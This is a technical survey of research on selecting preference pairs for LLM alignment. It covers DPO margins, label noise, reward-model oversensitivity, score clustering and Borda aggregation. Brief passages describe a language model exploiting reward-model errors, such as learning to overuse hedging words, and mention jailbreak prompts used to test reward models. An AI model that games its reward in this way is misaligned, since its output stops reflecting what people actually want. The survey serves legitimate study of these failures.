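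Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for keeping the pairs that the other methods discard. In DPO, the strength of a pair's effect on the model is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^gap)

where the gap is the model's current implicit margin. The weight is 0.5 when the gap is 0 and 0.05 when it is 3, so a pair that the model already separates widely has little left to teach. The researchers measured the gaps with an existing model that had already been through DPO, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and trained other models on them.

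One reply to this argument is to lower β, the constant that multiplies the change in log-probability. If that change is 30 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, a β of 0.1 gives a gap of 3 and a weight of 0.05. A β of 0.01 gives a gap of 0.3 and a weight of 0.43, so the pair keeps contributing. With β at 0.01, Deng and colleagues trained on only 3,000 wide-margin pairs, a twentieth of the data, and matched the results of training on the full dataset.

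Qi and colleagues first used their selected pairs to train reward models with 2 billion parameters, then tested the models on RewardBench. The table shows percentage accuracy overall and on Chat-Hard, the part of the benchmark where the better chat response is hard to spot.

| Training data | Overall: closest 10% | Overall: random 10% | Overall: all pairs | Chat-Hard: closest 10% | Chat-Hard: random 10% | Chat-Hard: all pairs |
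|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Training on the closest pairs worked better than training on random pairs for every dataset. The advantage was larger on Chat-Hard, where the closest pairs also beat the full data on three of the four datasets. This is the best evidence so far that models learn fine distinctions from close pairs. It is indirect, because each Chat-Hard question has a clearly correct choice, whereas two middling responses may differ only in degree.

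The gains in language model training were smaller. When Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, the closest pairs beat random ones by about one point of length-controlled win rate on each dataset. On Skywork, the closest pairs beat the full data by 2.4 points, but a random tenth of the data also beat it by 1.5 points.

Using too few close pairs hurt the reward model's accuracy. Overall accuracy was 62.8% with the closest 5% of SHP, compared with 70.6% with the closest 10% and 71.1% with the closest 15%.

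### Wrong, close or too hard?

A pair can have a low margin because its label is wrong, because the two responses are about equally good, or because the model can't yet tell them apart. Removing a mislabeled pair should help any model. Removing a near-tie makes the data cleaner but also removes evidence that the responses were close. If a pair is too hard for a small model, removing it may help that model but prevent a larger one from learning from it.

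Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that pairs that are too hard harm training. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half and measured its loss on the other half. After repeating this three times, they called the pairs with the highest average loss difficult. Difficulty was stable, in that models trained on different data learned the same 300 test pairs in much the same order.

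The researchers then trained only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The lower figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gain. But performance also fell in the researchers' own runs, across four models and two datasets, when training included the difficult pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them from easy to difficult, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones.

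Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. With a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on the BeeS subset instead of the full data. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. If this trend continues, a filter tuned on small models would discard pairs that much larger models could learn from.

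Prior training may matter as well as size. Deng and colleagues also tested pairs whose two responses had similar scores on a measure of how much the prompt helps to predict the response. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has already learned to follow instructions, on 6,000 of these pairs gave a win rate of 35.0%, compared with 32.3% for the full dataset. For the less trained version of Llama-3-8B, pairs of this kind from the same dataset gave 11.1%, compared with 19.9% for the full dataset.

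To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the most difficult 40%. Performance still declined, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. This result makes it unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but many still could have been. If 30% were wrong, flipping every label would make 70% wrong. If the pairs were near-ties, their labels would be close to random both before and after flipping.

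A benchmark of 13 preference-data cleaning methods points more strongly to bad labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The most reliable method scored each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half disagreed with its label. The table compares this method with removing the pairs with the smallest gaps. Higher scores are better.

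| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove smallest gaps | Remove labels the majority disputes | Flip labels the majority disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs with disputed labels helped on all four datasets and always did better than removing pairs with small gaps. The small-gap method had an advantage because Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. It also used a signed gap, so it removed pairs with apparently reversed labels before close ones. Its modest gains therefore don't show that removing close pairs is useful in itself.

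Removing disputed pairs also worked better than flipping their labels on every dataset. If the labels had been wrong, flipping should have worked at least as well, since it corrects the error and keeps the data. Some of the pairs were probably near-ties, and the reward models may have been wrong about others.

The individual figures may not be fully reliable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models disputed cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27. Majority voting removes those pairs and others, yet it raised the score to 8.48. This is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between training runs or depend on how different removals interact.

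### The gap depends on the scorer

A pair can have a wide gap according to a reward model and a narrow one according to the model in training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that earlier studies had found benefits in selecting large explicit margins, which come from a reward model, and also in selecting small implicit ones. The two rules often disagree about the same pair, but they can be combined:

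value of a pair = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

A pair gets a high value when the reward model scores one response much higher than the other and the model in training hasn't yet learned the difference. Pairs of nearly equal quality get low values, as do pairs with a clear difference that the model has already learned.

The absolute values protect against errors by the reward model. In one example, the reward model favored a wrong answer by 6.2, while the model being trained favored the right one by 5.5. The pair scored 0.7 with the absolute values, below the dataset's average of 1.3, but would have scored 11.7 without them and looked extremely useful.

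Huang and colleagues used each rule to select 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, and trained two models on them. Selecting for large explicit margins and selecting for small implicit margins each beat random selection, but the combined measure did best. It beat random selection by 2.5 points of length-controlled win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 6.2 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. These results suggest that the best pairs for training are those in which a good judge sees a clear difference that the model does not yet see.

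The findings of Gao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, because both groups measured implicit margins. A pair's DPO loss rises as its implicit margin falls, so Gao's group discards as difficult the kind of pairs that Qi's group keeps. Qi's group also treats negative gaps as the smallest, so it first selects any pairs in which the scoring model favors the rejected response. Pairs like these produced very poor results in experiments by Deng and colleagues.

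One possible explanation is the choice of scoring model. Gao and colleagues trained their scoring model on half of the dataset, starting from the same model they later trained on the selected pairs. The benefit was smaller when they used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one. Qi and colleagues used a separate model that had already been aligned, so a pair with a small gap for that model may not have been especially hard for the model they trained.

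The studies also kept different shares of the data. Gao's group kept half of UltraFeedback and warned that keeping only the very easiest pairs works less well. Qi's group tested a version of that method with 10% of the data and got a win rate of 16.7%, compared with 17.5% for random pairs. That comparison is fair for someone who can use only 10% of the data, but it doesn't test the method at its recommended setting.

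Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, examined whether a pair's value depends on the model. They estimated each pair's influence by comparing its gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model, with the average gradient for a set of validation pairs. If the two point the same way, training on the pair should improve performance on the validation set.

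The researchers sorted 5,000 pairs by influence into three equal groups and continued training two small models on each group. The pairs with the least influence made the models worse on held-out pairs. The pairs with the most influence helped at first, but then the models overfitted, widening the gaps on a few pairs and narrowing them on many others. Only the middle group improved the models steadily.

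Implicit margins were fairly strongly correlated with influence, so the middle group tended to exclude both the lowest and the highest margins. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the widest gaps are not the most useful. It also suggests why selecting only large margins or only small ones can go wrong.

Computing influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues developed an approximation that took five minutes. It keeps pairs with mid-range values of the implicit margin and of the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation set. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting version in 86.6% of comparisons after training on 64% of the data, and in 77.8% after training on all of it.

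The method selected different pairs for different models, and the selections overlapped more within a model family than between families. After training only on the pairs the method discarded, Llama-3.1-8B still beat its starting version in 61 to 64% of comparisons on three benchmarks. A developer who publishes a filtered dataset may therefore be removing pairs that would help someone else's model.

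### Older work on data pruning

Researchers in image recognition and language classification had the same argument before preference data became important. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two classes. Easy examples lie far from the boundary and hard ones close to it. In this analysis, it is best to keep the easy examples when data are scarce and the hard ones when data are plentiful. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, and hard examples are needed to place it exactly.

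Pukdee and colleagues give similar advice on batch size, recommending wide margins for small datasets and better coverage for large ones. But Sorscher and colleagues' theory assumes that every label is correct. Preference labels are least reliable for close pairs, so a developer probably needs more data than the theory suggests before hard examples are worth keeping.

The amount of data can't explain all the disagreements over which preference pairs to keep. Deng et al. and Qi et al. both kept about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, but Deng et al. favored the widest margins and Qi et al. favored the narrowest.

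*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to separate difficult examples from mislabeled ones by tracking how confident a classifier is in each example's recorded label during training. An example is easy if confidence stays high, ambiguous if it fluctuates, and hard to learn if it stays low. Hard-to-learn examples are often mislabeled.

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data worked about as well as training on the full dataset on ordinary tests, and better on test data from other sources. With much smaller sets of ambiguous examples, training could fail altogether, but adding some easy examples fixed this. The poor result from the closest 5% of SHP may have a similar cause.

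Ambiguous examples in this sense are the closest parallel to useful close pairs. A single margin measured at the end of training can't identify them, because it doesn't show whether the model's predictions for a pair fluctuated during training or contradicted the label throughout. But the tasks in *Dataset Cartography* mostly had one agreed answer, so the result may not apply to pairs people disagree about.

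Pruning can also remove some categories more than others. When Sorscher and colleagues pruned ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, nearly all the measures they tried worsened the imbalance between classes and reduced accuracy. They had to add a rule that kept the classes more evenly represented.

### What win rates miss

Similarly, the filter in Gao and colleagues' experiments removed many math pairs because they were difficult. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the pairs. The researchers attribute part of the drop to formatting, because the model trained on the filtered pairs often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

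The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower on GSM8K with filtered data than with ordinary DPO. The chat benchmarks didn't show this drop. Xiao and colleagues found no such drop with their method, which changes the pair used for each prompt but keeps every prompt.

Training on only the closest pairs can also lower accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on RLHFlow data, and accuracy on reasoning questions was 69.9% with the closest tenth of pairs, 75.6% with a random tenth and 77.2% with all the data. On Skywork, accuracy was 61.4% with the closest tenth, 63.4% with a random tenth and 83.5% with all the data, so most of the loss there came from having less data.

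A win rate measures how good a model's own answers are, not how well it can rank mediocre ones. Length can also inflate the result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses, and Mistral-7B's win rate rose 16.4 points without length correction but 12.0 points with it.

Win rates don't measure calibration either. Gao and colleagues report that their filtered model was more accurate on test pairs and had wider margins between the chosen and rejected responses, and they count both as improvements. The higher accuracy suggests that the model orders responses better, but the wider margins are an improvement only if people agree with the model's choices correspondingly more often.

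## Where does fine discrimination matter, and where is it noise?

Fine discrimination matters most among the best responses, because reinforcement learning moves a language model toward whatever its reward model scores highest. It is noise between equally good responses. Reward models often give such responses very different scores, and merging those scores after training can help. But a developer can merge the right scores only if the reward model has learned which responses are close in quality, so the benefit of merging is not a reason to remove middling comparisons from the training data.

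### Equal responses with unequal scores

Most reward models score responses on a continuous scale, so exact ties almost never occur. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this apparent strength is a serious weakness. They separately measure discriminative ability, the chance that the better of two unequal responses gets the higher score, and specificity, the chance that two equally good responses get the same score. They call a reward model with low specificity oversensitive. Both measures count a gap below some tolerance as a tie.

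One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8. Across six correct names and two wrong ones, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%.

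A reward model that always ranks correct answers above wrong ones can still have this problem. Suppose it scores every wrong answer between −5 and 5 and every correct answer between 5 and 15. It would pass any ordinary accuracy test, yet two correct answers could be almost 10 points apart, while a wrong answer at 4 and a correct one at 6 differ by only 2.

Viswanathan and colleagues analyze this case on the assumption that scores spread evenly within each band. If ε is the tolerance as a fraction of the distance between the centers of the bands, then

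discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

A tolerance of 0.1 gives 99.5% and 19%, and a tolerance of 0.5 gives 87.5% and 75%. No tolerance brings the average of the two percentages above 83%. A single cutoff at 5, where the bands meet, gives 100% on both.

The proof assumes that quality comes in separate levels, in this case two. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. But if quality varies continuously, few responses are exactly equal, and a developer has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

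### The Ties test

RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in a section called Ties, which has 102 prompts with one or more correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The aim is for training to push a language model toward correctness more strongly than toward one particular correct answer.

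Viswanathan and colleagues applied their own measures to the same prompts. They treated all correct answers to a prompt as equal and all wrong answers as equal, with a tolerance of about 10% of the spread in scores.

They also tested reward clustering, a way to merge scores. It runs the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time, and estimates uncertainty from the variation in the scores. It then groups responses whose scores are probably close and replaces each score with its group's rank. The table compares this with the raw scores and with a simple split at the median. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, in percent.

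| Reward model | Raw scores | Clustered | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 | 67.6 / 60.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 66.5 / 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 85.4 / 56.0 | 65.7 / 58.7 |

Clustering raised the average of the two measures for all four reward models. Discriminative ability fell slightly for the Skywork models but a lot for GRM. A coarser scale helps only if its boundaries are in the right places. Splitting at the median did badly because it puts half the answers in the upper group, however many are correct. If six of eight answers are correct, two of them must land in the lower group.

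Clustering lowered all four reward models' scores on the benchmark. Skywork V1's score fell from 80 to 70, and the share of prompts on which every correct answer beat every wrong one fell from 99% to 75%. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the benchmark tolerates too much oversensitivity. They may be right, but after clustering, at least one wrong answer tied or beat a correct one on a quarter of the prompts.

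Their own measure has a weakness too. It counts all wrong answers as equal, so it penalizes a reward model for scoring a near miss above a nonsensical answer. On open-ended prompts, a reward model needs to make that kind of distinction to order middling responses.

### What oversensitivity does to training

Random errors would tend to average out over many examples, but oversensitivity is more harmful because the differences often follow a pattern, such as a preference for a certain style, which a language model can learn to exploit.

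To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on two kinds of pairs. In 80 or 90% of the pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, but the chosen one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

With raw scores, the language model first got better at following instructions, then worse as training continued. In the 80% version, it learned to hedge heavily. By step 112, its answer to a riddle used "possibly" over and over. With clustered scores, it hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

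A more realistic experiment used the four existing reward models, two strengths of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting version, and three benchmarks. Clustering improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues found no significant difference in the other 14. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the language model initially scored 47.2%.

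| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had damaged the model. But with Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, it lowered the average by 18 points. This drop does not count as significant because one of the three runs failed badly, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. Training on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way, so clustering may not be the cause, but three runs are too few to rule it out.

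All the experiments used one language model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO. The researchers also acknowledge that coarser rewards might slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

### When scores are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) shows that a language model can still learn slowly from a reward model that orders responses perfectly, if the reward model gives the language model's typical responses nearly equal scores.

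In reinforcement learning, the language model samples responses, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. In the simplest case, the push on a response with probability p is

p × (its score − the average score)

If four equally likely responses score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the pushes are 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. If they score 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the order is the same but every push is a hundredth as large. Multiplying the second set of scores by 100 would restore the larger pushes. Rescaling helps less when most of the reward model's range is used on responses the language model almost never gives, for instance when gibberish scores 0 and every normal response scores between 0.97 and 1.

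Razin and colleagues measure the separation with reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the average score. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times as long.

They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a language model quickly if it scores one very good response far above everything else. This result favors winner-based data, because it shows that a reward model can be useful without ordering the losers. The training time depends on how likely the language model initially is to produce that response.

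The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward. One version kept ArmoRM's ordering but compressed the gaps between its scores. The table shows four of the seven rewards, normalized to the same scale.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
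| Trained on the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on other responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models even worked better than training on the true reward. The less accurate models lost their advantage with longer training, because the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall as the language model exploited their errors. Accuracy also matters more when a developer uses the scores only to pick the best of several responses, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

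Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance helps only when it comes from real differences in quality. Suppose two correct answers score 11 and 5, and two wrong ones score 4 and 0. The average is 5, so the first correct answer gets a strong push and the second gets none, although they are equally good. The total variance is 15.5, of which 9 comes from the difference between correct and wrong answers and 6.5 from differences within each group. Replacing the scores with 1, 1, 0 and 0 removes the variance within groups, so both correct answers get the same push.

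Razin and colleagues' experiment can't settle this disagreement because it treats ArmoRM as the true reward, and so counts all of ArmoRM's distinctions as real, including any between equally good responses. ArmoRM had the lowest specificity of the four reward models in the Ties test, at 35%. The experiment shows that a wider spread of scores speeds up training, but not whether the spread reflects quality.

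### Precision among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gives the best argument for concentrating preference data on high-scoring responses. Because reinforcement learning ideally weights each response's original probability by e^(score/β), high-scoring responses dominate the trained model's output, especially when β is small. If scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of the original responses makes up 63% of the new output.

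Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for how errors in the scores affect the win rate, which is the chance that a response from the trained model beats one from the original. The table applies this formula to a reward model that reverses the order of responses in one part of the range and orders them correctly everywhere else.

| Part of the range in reverse order | Win rate, mild training (β = 1) | Win rate, strong training (β = 0.1) |
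|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 90.0% |
| Bottom half | 56.6% | 89.8% |
| Middle fifth | 58.1% | 89.9% |
| Top half | 55.6% | 59.5% |

With strong training, reversing the top half of the response ranking lowers performance by 30 points, while reversing the middle fifth has almost no effect. With mild training, the bottom half matters more, and errors there reduce an 8.2-point gain by 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide training effectively if it orders the high-quality responses correctly.

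However, "top" here means the best of what the language model produces for a given prompt. On a hard prompt, even the top tenth may be mediocre, so the reward model has to distinguish between mediocre responses.

Zhang and colleagues tested their idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and then refined it by comparing pairs of responses. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pairs from a broader set of strong models. The researchers used the rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers against those of a stronger version of the same model. The first two columns give win rates, and the last two give the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of stronger responses and pairs of weaker ones.

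| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

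Comparing great responses with each other gave better results than comparing good ones. A single pair of great responses mainly improved accuracy on stronger responses, while a single pair of good responses helped more with weaker ones. This suggests that comparisons help most in the part of the quality range they come from, which is a reason to expect some loss when a filter removes the middle of that range.

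The accuracy of 40 to 49% on stronger responses looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted every tie as an error and rubrics produce many ties. *LexReward* (2026) reports the same problem in law, where rubrics are often too coarse to separate responses of different quality and give them identical scores. Its solution is to train reward models to make finer distinctions, including among strong responses.

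Dominance filtering doesn't follow from this argument, even though both focus on the top responses. Zhang and colleagues' method repeatedly compares the two best responses. Pipelines that pair the winner with a random loser make that comparison only occasionally, and those that pair it with the worst loser don't make it.

Best-of-N data may also give too little resolution at the top, where it compresses the learned gaps between responses. Under the formula from Pukdee and colleagues, with four responses per batch, reward variance would fall to 4% of its original value if training spread all the output evenly across the top half. If the score rose evenly with percentile, the same shift would reduce the variance only to 25%.

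### Can judges make the finer distinctions?

Keeping more gradations is useful only if the judge can identify them. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OSReward*, a benchmark of 1,019 recorded attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on computers and phones. Human annotators labeled each attempt a success or a failure. They also graded the 440 successes on efficiency (how few steps the agent wasted) and alignment (how well its actions matched the task).

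The best of 27 AI judges at telling success from failure, Claude Opus 4.8, was correct 89.7% of the time. On the finer grades, alignment and efficiency, the best result was 63.5%, from GPT-5.5. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the second is the average share of attempts at each level that the judge graded correctly. A judge that gave every attempt the same grade would get 50% on alignment, which has two levels in the data, and 33% on efficiency, which has three. GPT-5.5 graded efficiency fairly well, at 68.2%, but its 58.7% on alignment was not far above chance. Judges tended to give almost every attempt the top rating on alignment.

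Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges rank quality levels better than they score them. If so, comparisons would be a better source of fine distinctions than direct grades. But the rankings are weak too, since the best result was only 66.7%, where chance is 50%. The test also covers only successful attempts, so it doesn't measure how well the judges rank failures by how close they came to succeeding.

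The same researchers trained two judges on attempts where several strong AI judges had agreed almost unanimously, dropping what they call the "ambiguous middle". The larger judge identified success or failure correctly 85.6% of the time, and 62.7% on a harder subset drawn mostly from cases that had divided the human annotators. The best judge scored 69.7% on that subset, so the larger judge still performed reasonably on difficult examples despite training without ambiguous ones. On the finer grades, the larger judge scored 56.8% and the smaller 49.0%. These low scores are weak evidence against filtering, because the training labels recorded only success or failure and the unfiltered judges also struggled.

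High accuracy on a standard benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model's finer judgments are reliable. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) selected the pairs on which reward models disagreed most and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork V2, which had the top score in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs. An older and larger Skywork model agreed on 91.6%. Skywork V2's training data had passed a strict agreement filter, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that the filter caused the gap.

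### Merging equals after training

Reward clustering and dominance filtering both produce a coarser scale. Clustering takes a reward model that has already learned to order responses and merges responses with similar scores. The original scores remain available, so a developer can change the tolerance or undo the merging. Dominance filtering instead removes comparisons before the reward model has learned from them.

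Suppose a reward model has learned to score A, B, C and D as 3, 2, 1 and 0. Merging neighbors gives two sensible groups, A with B and C with D. A reward model trained only on comparisons between A and D has no direct evidence about B and C. If it happens to score B close to D, clustering will group B with D and make the error harder to see.

Merging can also happen during training. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update a reward model while using it to train a language model. Their method groups new responses by whether they score above or below the expected score for the prompt, and ignores those close to it. The loss pulls scores in the upper group toward one another instead of ranking them. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. But the reward model had already learned from ordinary preference pairs, and the method includes responses closer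 to the expected score as training goes on.

Dominance filtering, by contrast, can create false distinctions. If every response in a group is equally good, the filter still keeps a "winner", which the judge may have chosen for its style. This could happen often, because a language model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all four responses in a group right 66% of the time. A pipeline that pairs the best response with the worst would then produce mostly pairs that reflect style or chance. In the hedging experiment, a 20% share of such pairs was enough to spoil training. Those pairs all favored the same habit, though, while arbitrary preferences in real data may partly cancel out.

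A minimum score gap, like the one *MINT* uses, would remove many of these pairs unless the judge gives equal responses very different scores. Skywork V1's 18-point gap between two Wimbledon champions would pass almost any such filter.

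## What happens to cases on which people disagree?

Dominance filtering can hide disagreement while keeping the responses that cause it. A response that half of people love still wins often, but the filter removes many of the votes against it. Consensus filters instead remove most of the pairs on which people disagree. Keeping the dissenting votes isn't enough, because a reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a split in opinion.

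### Two kinds of middle

Suppose people rate an adequate response and a divisive response from 1 to 5. Everyone gives the adequate response a 3. Half of people give the divisive response a 5, and the other half give it a 1. Each response wins 50% of its comparisons against a reference response that everyone rates 3. People choose at random between the adequate response and the reference because they rate them equally, whereas only the half who gave the divisive response a 5 choose it over the reference. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these comparisons gives all three responses the same score.

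Vote counts can't distinguish the two cases either, and a filter that keeps only pairs on which three people agree removes three quarters of each kind. Asking the same people again would help, because they would always repeat their choice about the divisive response but would repeat their choice about the adequate one only half the time.

Comparisons with better and worse responses would also help distinguish the adequate response from the divisive one. The adequate response always beats a response that everyone rates 2 and always loses to one that everyone rates 4, while the divisive response wins half its comparisons with each.

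Dominance filtering removes much of this evidence. Suppose the divisive response is in a group with three others that everyone rates 4, 3 and 2, and one randomly chosen person judges each group. An admirer ranks the divisive response first, and a critic ranks it last. The table shows how often the divisive response wins in the remaining data.

| Opponent | All pairs | Winner with each loser | Winner with worst loser |
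|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 by everyone | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Rated 3 by everyone | 50% | 100% | no pairs |
| Rated 2 by everyone | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Pairing the winner with the worst loser removes every sign of disagreement. Admirers of a divisive response contribute only pairs in which it beats the 2, and critics only pairs in which it loses to the 4. The divisive response therefore looks like a middling one that nobody disputes. Requiring three judges to agree on the winner would discard three quarters of the groups and leave the same pattern in the rest.

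### How training combines conflicting preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't see. It could be the annotator's identity or income, or the criterion they were applying. They prove that if a developer has unlimited data and compares all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count:

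Borda count of a = average, over the other responses b, of the chance that a beats b

The Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each voter's ballot. It explains why, in the earlier example with brief, thorough and flawed answers, training on every pair ranks the thorough answer above the brief one, even though 60% of people put the brief one first. The thorough answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the brief answer and all of those with the flawed one, which average to a Borda count of 70%. The brief answer's Borda count is 60%, and the flawed answer's is 20%.

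*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this result as a known failure of the Borda rule, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. The result also depends on which responses are in the pool, since the brief answer would come first if the flawed one were removed.

The Borda count can also rank responses differently from average utility, which is how much a response is worth to people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes. The grant information is worth 10 to them and nothing to everyone else, while some other content is worth 1 to everyone. The grant information is worth more on average (2 versus 1), but 80% of users prefer the other content, so training ranks the other content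 first.

The reason is that comparisons record which response someone prefers but not how strongly. This isn't always a drawback. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

If disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response, the Borda count and average utility usually produce the same order. Divisive responses break that condition. The researchers tested this with artificial items numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an item below 0.8 at its own number, but half of people value an item at 0.8 or above at twice its number and the other half value it at nothing. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an item at 0.9, worth 0.9 on average, level with an undisputed item worth 0.4.

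Keeping every comparison would not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The effect also appears in a real dataset, HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Reward models trained on this data were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both. The combined model never learned which criterion each label reflected, so it mixed the two.

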